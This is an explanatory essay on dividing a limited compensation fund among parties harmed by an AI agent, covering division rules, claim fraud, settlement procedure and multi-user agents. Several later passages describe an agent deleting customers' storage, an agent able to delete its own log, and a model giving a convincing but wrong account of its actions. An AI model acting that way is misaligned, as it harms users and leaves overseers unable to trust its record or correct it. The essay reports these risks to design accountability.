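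Reserving half of the fund for the individuals would not solve the problem in the example. The 90 who filed lost a total of $9,000, so $31,000 of the $40,000 reserved for them would be left over. Paying the individuals automatically would help much more. If 55% of them cashed their checks and the claimants then shared what was left, the individuals would receive about $30,300 and the businesses about $49,700. If automatic payment is impossible, the administrator can compare the groups' claims rates before the deadline and send reminders to the group with the lower rate.

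## How can claims be checked without deterring honest claimants?

Short claim forms encourage more people with honest claims to apply, but they also make lying easier. An administrator has to rely mostly on what claimants report, and claimants know that asking for more never lowers their award.

The table shows how much more one claimant in the three-party example would receive by adding $10,000 to a true claim while the other two stay honest.

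| Rule | Freelancer claims $20,000 | Clinic claims $40,000 | Retailer claims $70,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $3,273 | $2,545 | $1,455 |
| Constrained equal awards | $3,333 | $0 | $0 |
| Constrained equal losses | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Talmud | $5,000 | $2,500 | $0 |

Each rule rewards at least one claimant for lying, at the others' expense. Under the proportional rule, the freelancer gains $3,273 by lying, which costs the clinic $1,091 and the retailer $2,182.

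If claimants could lie without penalty, the choice of rule would hardly matter. Ashlagi, Karagözoğlu and Klaus showed in 2012 that when everyone can claim any amount up to the same limit without penalty, any rule that meets a few basic conditions leads to an equal split. With a limit of $40,000, all three would claim $40,000 and each would receive $13,333, which is more than the freelancer lost.

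Courts and administrators ask for evidence and punish false claims. But honest claimants also have to find records and pay lawyers, and some will claim less than they lost, or nothing, if proving a loss would cost more than the compensation for it.

### How much proof can cost

Yosef Zumer, Erel Segal-Halevi and David Sarne worked out how to balance these two problems in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, published in November 2026. In their model, each dollar of true loss costs a fixed amount to claim, and each false dollar costs at least as much, including any penalties:

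net result = award − (p_T × true dollars claimed) − (p_F × false dollars claimed)

A claimant compares these costs with what one more dollar of claim adds to the award. If the last honest dollar adds 5 cents and costs 10 cents to prove, the claimant leaves it out. If a false dollar adds 60 cents and costs 50 cents, the claimant puts it in. A rule therefore guarantees honest claims only when both of these conditions hold:

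p_T ≤ the smallest gain from claiming one more dollar

p_F ≥ the largest gain from claiming one more dollar

The smallest and largest gains here cover every possible fund and set of claims in which the money runs short.

Every rule is limited in how it can set the amount that claiming another dollar adds to an award. Suppose three people each claim the whole $40,000. They receive $13,333 on average, or 33 cents per dollar claimed, so at least one of those dollars added 33 cents or less to an award. If they each claim $20,000, the average award is still $13,333, which is now 67 cents per dollar claimed, so at least one dollar added 67 cents or more. With N claimants, the smallest gain from claiming another dollar is at most 1/N of a dollar, and the largest is at least 1 − 1/N.

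TAL-1/N, a variant of the Talmud rule, reaches both limits. It pays each claimant 1/N of their claim and divides the rest of the fund by applying constrained equal losses to the unpaid parts. In the three-party example, a third of each claim is $3,333, $10,000 and $20,000. The remaining $6,667 all goes to the retailer, whose unpaid part is by far the largest, so the awards are $3,333, $10,000 and $26,667. With three claimants, the rule guarantees honest claims if honest proof costs at most 33 cents per dollar and lying costs at least 67 cents.

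However, the model doesn't allow anyone to claim more than the whole fund, and the retailer's $60,000 claim exceeds the $40,000 available. Without that limit, the retailer would receive $26,667 for any claim of $46,667 or more, so it would save money by not proving the last $13,333. Capping its claim at $40,000 restores the guarantee and changes the awards to $3,333, $13,333 and $23,333, which moves $3,333 from the retailer to the clinic.

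Suppose the cap is in place, and proving a real loss costs 20 cents per dollar claimed while faking one costs 70 cents. The freelancer's honest claim of $10,000 would bring in $3,333 and cost $2,000, for a net gain of $1,333. Claiming only $5,000 would reduce the net gain to $667. Claiming $20,000 would raise the award to $6,667 but cost $9,000, for a net loss of $2,333.

The guarantee is expensive even when nobody lies. At 20 cents per dollar, the three parties would spend $16,000 proving their capped claims, which is 40% of the fund. Its conditions also quickly become harder to meet as the group grows. With 10 claimants, honest proof can cost at most 10 cents per dollar claimed, and lying must cost at least 90 cents. With 1,000 claimants, honest proof can cost at most a tenth of a cent, and lying must cost at least 99.9 cents. Stricter checks usually raise both costs, so TAL-1/N is realistic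 only for small groups.

The model also assumes that costs rise steadily with the size of the claim, but finding old invoices can take as long for a small loss as for a large one. If proof cost everyone a flat $4,500, the freelancer would not file for a proportional award of $4,000, while the retailer would still file. The guarantee also holds only when the fund is too small to cover the real losses. If the fund held $105,000, any claimant could exaggerate by $5,000 and receive the full $5,000 under any rule.

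### When the proportional rule is good enough

Zumer and colleagues prove that the proportional rule cannot guarantee honest claims if honest proof costs anything at all. This sounds worse than it is, because the proof depends on extreme cases. Under the proportional rule, claiming one more dollar adds

(E / C) × (1 − cᵢ / C)

to the award, where E is the fund, C is the total claimed and cᵢ is the claimant's own claim. If the retailer claimed $40,000 against a $40,000 fund and everyone else together claimed $1,000, its last dollar would bring in only 2.4 cents, and even cheap proof might not be worth the cost. At the other extreme, a small claimant gains almost a full dollar from each false dollar when the fund is just short of covering everyone.

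The three-party example is less extreme. Claiming one more dollar brings the freelancer 36 cents, the clinic 28 cents and the retailer 16 cents. All three do best by telling the truth if the others do, as long as honest proof costs no more than 16 cents per dollar claimed and lying costs at least 36 cents. In a large group with no dominant claim, the limits on both costs are close to the percentage that the fund pays. If it pays 40 cents on the dollar, honest proof can cost nearly 40 cents and lying needs to cost only about 40 cents. An administrator who roughly knows the size of the claims can therefore often keep the proportional rule, and should worry mainly when one claim is much larger than the rest.

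### One loss, several accounts

Claimants can also cheat by dividing their loss among several accounts, even if they don't exaggerate the total. The table shows what happens under constrained equal awards if the retailer does this.

| Retailer's accounts | Freelancer | Clinic | Retailer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 account claiming $60,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 accounts claiming $30,000 each | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
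| 6 accounts claiming $10,000 each | $5,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| 60 accounts claiming $1,000 each | $645 | $645 | $38,710 |

Under the proportional rule, the retailer would receive $24,000 every time. O'Neill proved in 1982 that this is the only rule under which splitting or merging claims never changes the total award, given a few mild conditions such as treating equal claims equally.

Constrained equal losses has the opposite weakness. The freelancer and the clinic receive $5,000 between them if they file separately, but $10,000 if they file a single claim for $40,000. They could do this without lying, by signing both claims over to the same company. TAL-1/N is vulnerable to splitting when it caps claims at the size of the fund. The retailer would avoid the cap by filing as two claimants, and would receive $25,000 instead of $23,333.

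Where people can easily open new accounts, a fund should avoid equal shares and guaranteed minimums unless it can confirm that each account belongs to a different person. It can also base payments on something claimants cannot multiply, such as the listed books in *Bartz*, where an author would gain nothing by opening a second account.

O'Neill's result applies only to people who split a real loss. Someone who opens an account and invents a loss gains even under the proportional rule.

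### What happens when a fund asks for documents

Five settlement administrators, which handle roughly half of consumer finance class actions, told the CFPB that claims rates fall by nearly 90% when claimants have to provide documents. A drop that large would reduce the FTC's median claims rate of 9% to about 1%. The 90% estimate comes from interviews, not from a comparison of similar settlements, so the true effect could be quite different.

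The administrators also could not say how many of the missing claims were false. Probably few were, since the interviews took place before automated fraud became common. The Ontario Bar Association's *Attack of the Bots* explains that administrators used to accept small claims without receipts because the risk seemed minimal: "why bother committing fraud for $5?" If few were false, most of the people who gave up were probably owed money.

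Asking questions has a much smaller effect. The administrators said that a form requiring only a signature gets 5% to 10% more claims than one with specific questions. A fund could therefore ask for a detail it can check against its own records, such as the date of a lost booking, and request documents only when the answer doesn't match.

Claim forms often used to require a signature under penalty of perjury, but Class Defense Blog notes that this is now far less common. Such a signature is almost no burden on an honest person and gives real claimants a reason not to exaggerate, but it won't deter someone who signs under an invented identity.

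### Fake claimants in bulk

Invented claimants have become a serious problem. Digital Disbursements counted the submitted claims that showed strong signs of fraud:

| Year | Suspicious claims | Settlements awarded to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 421,584 | 80 |
| 2022 | 1,970,381 | 175 |
| 2023 | 80,879,604 | 323 |
| 2024 | 48,348,541 | 558 |

The company's business grew about fourfold between 2021 and 2023, which explains little of the 190-fold rise in suspicious claims. Suspicious claims declined in 2024, but people kept trying to submit them. The company blocked another 723 million attempts that year before anyone could submit them, compared with 26 million in 2023, when its filter ran for only part of the year.

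These are counts of suspicious claims, not proven fraud, and the company sells fraud screening. One warning sign is a payment address that appears on several claims, but some settlements allow more than one claim per household. Bulk filers also often use Hotmail and Outlook addresses, but so do some honest claimants.

According to ClaimScore, a screening firm whose data appears in the same report, 67% of the fraud it identified in 2024 used invented identities, 26% used identities that mixed real and fake details, and 7% came from people filing repeatedly under variations of their own details. A rule that discourages splitting would therefore do little about most of this fraud.

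False claims can far outnumber real ones, as a settlement over YouTube's face-blurring tool shows. The parties estimated that about 20,000 people were eligible, but more than 340,000 claims arrived, according to Top Class Actions (2026). The administrator accepted 4,501 claims, each due about $900. Dividing the same money among all 340,000 would have paid about $12 per claim. Daily Journal's *Judge flags mass fraud concerns in YouTube biometric data settlement* (2026) reports that the judge asked whether the administrator had also rejected legitimate claimants.

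The judge was right to ask, because wrongly rejecting an honest claimant costs that person $900, while accepting one false claim costs each accepted claimant about 20 cents. But when so many claims are false, even a very accurate filter can let in a lot of them. If 4,500 of the 340,000 claims were honest, a filter that caught 99% of the false ones and wrongly rejected 5% of the honest ones would accept 4,275 honest claims and 3,355 false ones. People who were owed nothing would then receive 44% of the money.

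In another case, the administrator of a $30 million settlement over children's data on YouTube had received more than 4 million claims by mid-December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gets Final Nod to End YouTube Young Viewer Privacy Suit* (2026). Atkins (2026) reported in *Google's $30M Kids' Data Deal OK'd As Class Attys Get $9M* that the judge approved the settlement despite concern that millions of the claims appeared fraudulent. If every claim were accepted, the fund could pay at most about $5 for each after the lawyers' $9 million.

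A criminal case from July 2026 suggests how little it can cost to file false claims. In *Greece man arrested, charged with stealing hundreds of thousands of dollars*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of New York accuses a man in upstate New York of collecting about $1.3 million from 107 settlements over four years, in some 27,000 payments. Claims Journal's *After Losing Job and Crypto, Man Falsely Claimed $1.3M* (2026) reports that, according to an FBI affidavit, he told agents he used a fake-name generator and paid someone abroad $600 a month to file the claims. Even if he paid for all 48 months, the total would be $28,800, or about 2 cents for every dollar received. Authorities later seized about $1.2 million, and he could face prison if convicted, but these risks may not deter someone who doesn't expect to get caught.

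Document requirements also failed to stop him, if the charges are true. Investigators say he used forged driver's licenses to obtain nine payments worth $27,060 from a settlement over diesel vehicles. He allegedly received another 437 payments from a fund for users of a video platform.

Checking where the money goes may work better than asking every claimant for more paperwork. According to the affidavit, once administrators approved a claim, the accused man would change the mailing address so that the check came to his home. An administrator who compared addresses again just before paying might have noticed the change, without asking anything more of honest claimants. Digital payments would have been harder to trace this way because he allegedly used 480 bank accounts.

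### When the agent's logs can prove the loss

The software that runs an AI agent can keep a log, an automatic record of the commands the agent ran, the files it changed and when. If the log shows that the agent deleted a retailer's order records, the retailer doesn't have to prove the deletion. Someone whose files the agent never touched would also find it hard to claim that the agent deleted them.

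When a loss appears in the log, an honest claimant can prove it at almost no cost. This removes the main objection to the proportional rule, which guarantees honest claims in the model by Zumer and colleagues if honest proof is free and each falsely claimed dollar costs the claimant at least a dollar. Logs could also make automatic payment possible. The CFPB quotes guidance that American judges should consider "whether a claims process is necessary at all" when the defendant already has the data to pay people.

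But company records are often incomplete. The CFPB notes that sometimes only the customer knows whether they qualify, and that companies can lose track of customers after a merger. An agent's log also records only what the agent did, not what happened to people as a result. In the PocketOS case, a log could have shown which database the agent deleted and when, but not how many hours the rental businesses spent rebuilding their bookings or which renters went elsewhere.

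Paying only for losses recorded in the agent's log would favor people whose losses are easy to record. Suppose the log proves $8,000 of the freelancer's loss, $12,000 of the clinic's and $54,000 of the retailer's. Most of the clinic's loss came from canceled appointments, which the log doesn't show.

| | Freelancer | Clinic | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True loss | $10,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
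| Loss shown in the log | $8,000 | $12,000 | $54,000 |
| Proportional award for the true loss | $4,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| Proportional award for the logged loss only | $4,324 | $6,486 | $29,189 |

The clinic would lose almost half of its award. A better approach is to fill in each claim from the log and let people add other losses with evidence. If the administrator expects total claims of about $100,000, it can immediately pay 40% of the $74,000 in logged losses, or $29,600, without asking anyone for documents. The remaining $10,400 is enough to pay 40% of the other $26,000 once claimants have proved it. If proof costs 10 cents per dollar of loss, claimants spend $2,600 instead of the $10,000 they would spend proving every loss.

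The log also needs checking, because the operator usually keeps it and has a reason to leave entries out if it must pay for the harm. An agent can delete its own log, as would have happened at PocketOS if the log had been in the same storage volume as the backups. An agent's later explanation cannot replace the log, because a language model can give a convincing but wrong account of events. The operator should therefore store a copy of the log where the agent cannot change it, preferably with an outside company, and let each injured party see and dispute the entries about their own loss.

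## Who should decide the division?

The operator of an AI agent usually holds the agent's log, so it often knows more than anyone else about who lost what. But the operator may also owe the money, which makes it a poor choice to decide the division. Most other candidates have a similar problem, because people who know the claims well tend to have a stake in them.

| Who decides | What they know | What they stand to gain | Who can overrule them |
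|---|---|---|---|
| Party that caused the harm | Its own records | Lower payments, and goodwill from customers it wants to keep | A court, if someone sues |
| Its insurer | The policy limit and the claims received so far | Protection from a bad-faith suit | A court, usually afterwards |
| Claimants' lawyers | Each client's file | Fees, which depend on clients accepting | Each client, by refusing |
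| Claimants, by vote | Their own losses | A larger share for the winning side | A judge, in a bankruptcy |
| Special master | What claimants submit | Fees and future appointments | Usually a judge, sometimes nobody |
| Court | What the parties present | A shorter list of pending cases | A higher court |
| Legislature | Little about any one loss | Votes, or protection for an industry | Voters, and courts on constitutional grounds |

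### Why defendants leave the division to the other side

Every claim can raise a company's bill until the company agrees to a fixed total, after which it pays the same however the claimants share the money. In the usual private settlement of a mass tort, as Baker (2020) describes it in *Mass Tort Remedies and the Puzzle of the Disappearing Defendant*, the defendant offers a maximum lump sum for a list of named claimants and typically has no part in setting anyone's award. The defendant can cancel the deal if too few claimants accept.

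Baker suggests several reasons for this. The company mainly wants to end the litigation, and the claimants' lawyers know better which clients have strong cases and what division would persuade most clients to sign. Valuing each claim also requires reading thousands of medical records and paying experts. A lump sum shifts that cost to the claimants and lets the company announce a settlement sooner. The few who refuse pose little threat, since taking one of these cases to trial can cost more than $250,000 and few lawyers would risk that on a single client.

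This reasoning fits a drug company better than the operator of an AI agent, because the operator may want to keep some of the injured parties as customers. If the retailer in the three-party example pays the operator $20,000 a year and the clinic does no business with it, the operator gains by favoring the retailer even after the fund is fixed at $40,000.

### One lawyer, many clients

Dividing the money then usually falls to the claimants' lawyers, who may represent hundreds of people with competing claims on it. A lawyer who takes a third of the fund earns the same fee from any division that everyone accepts, but nothing from clients who refuse. Participation thresholds like the one in the Vioxx settlement also push lawyers to favor small claims.

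The American Bar Association's general rule on conflicts of interest would arguably forbid a lawyer to divide money among clients. A second rule, which every state has adopted in some form, allows it only if the lawyer tells each client about all the claims in the settlement and what each person will receive, and each client then consents in writing. Clients generally cannot consent before there is a specific offer. In the three-party example, the freelancer would have to learn that the retailer was getting $24,000 before accepting $4,000. The article from JAMS advises lawyers to disclose the amounts without the names, which protects privacy but still lets clients compare payments.

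Consenting to a division protects people only if they can afford to refuse it. The freelancer might accept a division they thought unfair because it would not be sensible to spend $250,000 on a trial over $10,000.

Hiring a special master doesn't remove the conflict either. Baker points out that a neutral special master hired by the lawyer faces the same competing claims and often starts from a formula that the lawyers drafted. The lawyer still owes every client the same disclosures. Claimants also tend to bear the special master's fee even when the defendant pays it, because a defendant with a fixed budget will put that much less into the fund. Baker thinks special masters help most when several law firms have clients in one settlement and disagree about how to weigh different injuries. Baker has worked as a special master, so these doubts go against Baker's own interest. But Baker also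 advises law firms on settlements, and the conclusion that lawyers may divide the money themselves suits that work.

### Separate lawyers for separate groups

In a class action, most members have never met the lawyers who negotiate for them, so courts ask for more than consent. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor* (1997). Twenty former asbestos manufacturers had agreed on a settlement with lawyers for everyone who had been exposed to their asbestos and had not yet sued, a class that could have included millions of people. Nine people and their families represented the class. More than half of the nine said they were already ill, and the others had no symptoms yet.

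People who were already ill wanted generous payments immediately, while those who might fall ill later needed the money to last and keep up with inflation. The settlement made no adjustment for inflation and capped the number of claims paid each year for each disease. The Court refused to allow the class, partly because the negotiations had offered "no structural assurance of fair and adequate representation" for the different groups. It quoted an appeals court's view that each subgroup needs representatives who understand that they speak only for that subgroup.

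The Court found a conflict even though the manufacturers had enough money to pay what they had promised. The conflict is sharper when the fund is fixed, so Souter's opinion in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard Corp.* (1999) required the process for dividing a limited fund to address any conflicting interests within the class.

Separate lawyers cost money, so the parties should be split into groups only where their interests conflict. If each lawyer cost $3,000, giving one to every party in the three-party example would use $9,000 of the $40,000. The freelancer and the clinic both do best under equal awards, next best under the proportional rule and worst under equal losses. They could share a lawyer if those were the only options, but the retailer ranks them in the opposite order and would need its own.

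A judge must also approve any class settlement. Rule 23, as printed in the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2019, with the 2018 amendments), requires the judge to consider whether the proposal "treats class members equitably relative to each other." Equitable does not have to mean equal, and the rule doesn't name a formula, so a judge could reasonably approve either the proportional rule or a settlement grid. The requirement is more useful for rejecting an unjustifiable division than for choosing between two reasonable ones.

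Most mass tort settlements, however, fall outside Rule 23 because they are not class actions. Federal courts often send similar lawsuits from around the country to one judge, a procedure called multidistrict litigation. Burch (2023) explains in *MDL for the People* that the procedure assumes each person's own lawyer will look after them, so judges see no need to check for conflicts of interest as they would in a class action. These judges resolve 99% of the cases, although in theory the cases return to their original courts for trial. A lawyer with a thousand clients can therefore divide a settlement with less outside supervision than in a class action, although the conflict of interest is much the same.

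### Letting the claimants vote

A vote takes the decision away from the lawyers, but whoever writes the voting rule can determine the result. In the three-party example, the equal-awards rule beats the equal-losses rule if each party has one vote, but loses if votes are weighted by loss. Adding the proportional rule as a third option changes neither result, even though no party ranks it last.

American bankruptcy law counts votes both by creditor and by dollar. A class of creditors accepts a plan if more than half of those voting are in favor and they hold at least two-thirds of the dollars owed to those voting. In the example, a plan would need support from the retailer and at least one other party. The retailer would block equal awards, and the other two would block equal losses. If the proportional rule were the default when a vote failed, it would apply here.

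That result depends on limiting the options. If anyone could propose any division, the retailer could offer the freelancer $5,000 and keep $35,000. Both would do better than under the proportional rule, and together they have two of the three votes and 70% of the dollars. The clinic would get nothing. If each party had one vote, the freelancer and the clinic could pay themselves in full and leave the retailer with nothing. Bankruptcy law guards against this by requiring the same treatment for every claim in a class unless a creditor agrees to less. It also guarantees anyone who votes no at least what they would receive if the company were closed and sold off.

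The plan for an asbestos trust needs a larger majority, at least 75% of the claimants who vote. Each vote counts equally, so people with mild symptoms can outvote people who are dying. People who are not yet ill cannot vote, so the court appoints someone to represent them, and the trust must treat present and future claims in much the same way.

Courts must also decide how much weight each vote gets when nobody has measured the claims. In the bankruptcy of Quigley, a Pfizer subsidiary that had made products containing asbestos, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York refused to count every claim as $1, which would have made the vote by dollars identical to the vote by head. It weighted each vote by the value the plan gave the injury, and cut the weight of settled claims by 90%. People who have settled usually have less to lose from a bad plan. If the retailer had settled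 and a court applied the same discount, the weights would be 10 for the freelancer, 30 for the clinic and 6 for the retailer. The clinic would then have 65% of the vote and could choose equal awards by itself.

People who stayed out of the Vioxx settlement kept their right to sue, but a bankruptcy vote binds the people who lose it.

### People who refuse

The Supreme Court limited that power in a case about Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. The Sackler family, which owned the company, had taken about $11 billion out of it before it went bankrupt. According to Faegre Drinker (2024), the family offered to return $4.325 billion in exchange for an end to all opioid claims against them, including claims of fraud. The plan would have paid individual victims between $3,500 and $48,000. More than 95% of the votes were in favor, but fewer than 20% of the creditors voted.

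In June 2024, the Court rejected the plan by five votes to four. It held that a bankruptcy plan cannot in effect cancel claims against someone who is not bankrupt unless the people with those claims consent, according to SCOTUSblog's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P.* The Congressional Research Service explains that the majority saw the Sacklers as seeking the main benefit of bankruptcy without putting all their assets into it. The law makes a specific exception for asbestos claims, according to Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Bankruptcy Update* (2024).

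Justice Kavanaugh's dissent in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P.* (2024) called the decision devastating for more than 100,000 opioid victims and their families, who he said were losing money they had long fought for. The victims had to wait longer, but the Sackler family and the creditors negotiated a new plan with a larger payment. It releases only the claims of people who agree, and a bankruptcy judge approved it in November 2025.

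One party's refusal to settle can still cost the others money. Suppose the operator in the three-party example is bankrupt, and its owner offers to add $20,000 to the fund if all three parties give up their claims against the owner. The offer would raise payments under the proportional rule from 40 to 60 cents on the dollar. If the retailer refused and the owner withdrew the offer, the freelancer would lose $2,000 and the clinic $6,000. That is a good reason to ask the retailer to agree, but it doesn't give the other two the right to settle the retailer's claim. The owner could also offer a total of $8,000 to the two who are willing to settle, which would pay them just as much.

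### How the Alabama DDT fund was designed

A settlement over the pesticide DDT shows what a special master does when the parties have agreed on a total but not on how to divide it. DDT from a plant owned by the chemical company Olin had washed into a stream in northern Alabama and built up in the catfish that local people ate. About 1,200 residents settled for $10,000 each in 1981. In 1986, Olin agreed to pay $15 million to a much larger group, which grew to more than 13,000 people. The agreement barred Olin and its lawyers from any part in dividing the money.

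McGovern (1990), in *The Alabama DDT Settlement Fund*, describes the work from the inside, as the special master. McGovern wanted the fund's administrator, the claimants' lawyers and a guardian for the children to agree on a plan before it went to the judge. They considered and rejected four ideas:

- They turned down equal payments because they thought most of the claimants had met little or no DDT from the plant.
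- They turned down payments based on disability and need, partly because the lawyers feared a precedent for a system that would compete with lawsuits.
- They dropped a free clinic because the earlier claimants had preferred cash.
- They dropped a points system designed by public health experts because they had no authority for the number of points except their own judgment.

Claimants may want someone besides the lawyers to help decide how compensation is divided. The lawyers object to need-based payments because the precedent would hurt them in future cases, but that is no reason to pay these claimants differently.

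The final plan paid people whose blood contained more DDT than expected, and paid much more to those who also had a listed illness that a doctor confirmed. The group based the larger payments on jury verdicts and settlements in similar cases, so that its own values would not determine the amounts.

Interviewers had asked 662 claimants what they wanted. Cash was the first choice of 79%, but 36% could not name an amount, and many of these said they should get "whatever everyone else" received. McGovern took this as a reason to explain the differences in payment carefully, though it could equally have supported paying everyone the same. Equal payments would have been small. McGovern puts them at less than $100 each, but this is probably a misprint, since the roughly $9.3 million left for claimants comes to about $700 each.

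A technical choice caused some of the most serious complaints. The plan compared each person's blood with the normal level for people of the same age, sex and race. Groups with more past exposure to DDT, for example through work in cotton fields, had higher normal levels, so their members needed more of it in their blood to qualify. McGovern admits that this compounded earlier inequalities but defends it by arguing that the fund could not correct every past wrong. The health experts had insisted on the comparison as sound science, but whether to base payments on it was a moral question, and the claimants had as much standing to answer it as the experts did.

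The first checks went out in December 1988, two and a half years after the settlement. Most of the roughly 500 appeals concerned either confusion about the plan or something an appeal could not change: the total, the lawyers' fees or the DDT still near the river. McGovern thought people were still glad to have somewhere to complain, but conceded that the process had been too slow and expensive and that very few claimants had helped design it.

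### How claimants judge the process

Good treatment affects how people judge a procedure, even when it doesn't bring them more money. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Lind, MacCoun and colleagues, 1990) draws on a study for the research institute RAND, *Perception of Justice* (1989), which interviewed 286 people on both sides of personal injury cases in three counties in Virginia, Pennsylvania and Maryland. Participants rated trials and arbitration hearings as fairer than settlements that the two sides negotiated directly, apparently because they felt that their case got more respect in a hearing. Their judgments had little to do with how much they won or paid, or how long the case took.

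These were mostly small cases, and nobody had to share a fund with other victims. The September 11th fund comes closer because it paid many victims, although it had no fixed limit. Feinberg, its special master, posted sample awards online in advance and held hearings on 3,629 claims, according to FindLaw's *The Special Master's Report on the September 11th Victims Compensation Fund*. In a survey of 71 claimants, *Perceptions of Procedural and Distributive Justice* found that they were reasonably satisfied with the staff's impartiality and respect. They were less satisfied with the unequal awards and the deductions for life insurance, so respectful treatment evidently did not persuade them that the division was fair.

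Hadfield (2008), in *Framing the Choice Between Cash and the Courthouse*, asked people what they thought they had given up by taking money from the fund instead of suing. They mentioned information about what happened, a public finding of who was responsible, and a role in making sure something changed. Craig (2008), in *Choosing Cash or the Courthouse*, reports that Hadfield surveyed or interviewed more than 150 victims and relatives. More than half of those who used the fund called the choice difficult, and their most common reason for choosing it was to avoid the distress of a lawsuit. Hadfield reached only 10 of the roughly 100 people who sued, too few for statistical analysis.

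Silsby (2008) reports in *Choice Between Cash and the Courthouse* that Hadfield proposed either letting people take compensation without giving up their right to sue, or giving them a simpler way to demand answers. A defendant who is paying to end the lawsuits would be hard to persuade to accept the first. The second would cost a fund very little after an accident with an AI agent, because the operator could give every injured party an account of what the agent did and what has changed since.

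The harshest judgments come from multidistrict litigation. Burch and Williams (2022), in *Perceptions of Justice in Multidistrict Litigation*, heard from more than 200 claimants in 42 states:

| Finding | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with their lawyer | 64% |
| Did not understand what was happening in their case | 67% |
| Thought claims administrators had or used accurate information | 25% |
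| Attended a hearing | 1.3% |
| Felt the lawsuit achieved what they had hoped | 1.8% |

About 73% called the delay unreasonable, yet nearly 60% would have waited longer for a chance to tell their story. The 67% figure also casts doubt on informed consent, because people who don't understand their own case can hardly judge a table of other people's awards.

The survey's participants may not be typical claimants. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Plaintiffs in Mass Tort Cases Not Happy With Their Lawyers* notes that their cases concerned products aimed at women. In Lawsuit Information Center's *Survey Finding Flaws in MDL System Misses the Mark*, a lawyer who handles such cases calls the survey "absurdly flawed" and says it doesn't reflect most claimants. That lawyer has a stake in the answer, but people with a grievance may well have been more willing to take part. Even if the true rates were half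 those in the survey, about a third of claimants would not understand their own cases.

### Rules before the harm, or discretion after it

The September 11th fund gave its special master, Kenneth Feinberg, unusual freedom. Feinberg (2006) described the law as a "tremendous delegation of authority to one person," and claimants could not appeal to a court. He used a grid, but told PBS's *Compensation Fund* that he had total discretion over the final amount. After nearly three years in the role, he came to favor equal payments fixed by Congress. Sebok (2004), in *The Post September 11 Compensation of Different Victim Groups*, replied that equal payments would probably have made the fund much less successful.

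The best argument for fixing a rule in advance is that people can agree on it before they know whom it will help. After the accident, the freelancer and the retailer each know which rule pays them more, and will argue for it. Having a rule ready also spares people the years that the Alabama group spent designing one. But people can partly predict whom a rule will help, as when a large retailer guesses that its losses will be large. An injured stranger also has no say in a rule that an operator writes with its customers.

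A fixed rule can also produce a bad result in a case that nobody foresaw when writing it. Under the proportional rule, for example, the person who lost $40,000 when 4,000 others lost $10 each would still lose their home. Someone with discretion could see this at once, but could also favor whoever complains loudest, and the other claimants might never find out.

A small reserve provides most of the benefit of discretion while reducing other claimants' payments by a limited amount. The Alabama fund set aside up to 10% for later cancers and other unforeseen claims. In the three-party example, an administrator could hold back $4,000 and divide the other $36,000 proportionally, paying $3,600, $10,800 and $21,600. If nobody had an exceptional need, the reserve would be divided the same way, and everyone would receive the usual 40 cents on the dollar. If the freelancer faced eviction, a special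 master could give them the whole reserve, for a total of $7,600. The clinic would then receive $1,200 less than under proportional division, and the retailer $2,400 less. A 10% reserve would not have saved that person's home, so a fund that might face such cases needs a larger reserve or a rule that pays grave losses first.

The rule should also name the special master, or say how to choose one, and allow an appeal to someone else. If the parties wait until after the accident to choose, each will want the candidate most likely to favor them.

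## What should an agent that serves many users do after harming several of them?

A *multi-user agent*, meaning one AI agent that acts for several people whose interests may conflict, is in a worse position after harming several of them than the special masters and settlement administrators who divide compensation. Those administrators and special masters usually arrive after an accident they did not cause, and they learn most of what they know about the injured parties from the claims.

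Suppose the agent in the three-party example handles scheduling and invoices for the freelancer and the clinic. The retailer has never used it but keeps its order records on the same server. The agent then deletes the storage that all three depend on, so any report it makes about the losses also describes its own mistake. The freelancer and the clinic may both ask it to help them claim from the same $40,000. It holds the freelancer's contracts and the clinic's appointment book, and either party could use the other's records to dispute that party's claim. The retailer has no account with the agent, so it cannot ask what happened or correct what the agent reports about the retailer's loss.

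The agent also follows the operator's instructions. An instruction to keep refunds low may do little damage on an ordinary day, but after an accident it could bias the agent's estimate of every loss.

### Weighing one user against another

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the choice such an agent faces as a weighted sum. The agent looks for the action a that makes this total as large as possible:

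w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a)

Uᵢ measures how well the action serves user i, and wᵢ is the weight on that user's interests. The agent may consider only actions that obey fixed rules. It may not put a junior user's request ahead of a conflicting request from someone senior, and it may not reveal private information to anyone without permission.

The model leaves the weights to someone outside it. Dividing the $40,000 shows how much depends on them, and on how the agent measures what an award is worth to each party:

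| Measure of what an award is worth | Weights | Freelancer | Clinic | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of the loss repaid | Equal | $10,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Logarithm of the dollars paid | Equal | $10,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Logarithm of the dollars paid | In proportion to loss | $4,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| Minus the square of the unpaid loss | Equal | $0 | $5,000 | $35,000 |

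The last three rows are constrained equal awards, the proportional rule and constrained equal losses. A logarithm rises steeply over the first dollars and then flattens, so it favors whoever has received least. Squaring makes one large unpaid loss count for more than several small ones. If the agent counted dollars with equal weights, every division would score the same. Raising the retailer's weight by 1% would then give the retailer the whole fund. An agent that chooses its own weights and measures therefore also chooses the division rule, perhaps without anyone noticing.

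The sum also covers only users. The retailer isn't a user, so its weight is effectively zero, and the agent would pay the freelancer and the clinic in full, which takes exactly $40,000. Whoever sets the weights has to include injured parties who aren't users.

Yang and colleagues ranked users by authority in their tests, as an office might, but they warn against treating that ranking as a recommendation. They want an agent's operator to base authority on an explicit policy that others can audit, and users to be able to contest the agent's decisions. Rank would be a particularly poor guide to compensation after an accident, since a clinic's director has no more right to it than a freelancer does.

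### How well models follow rules for several people

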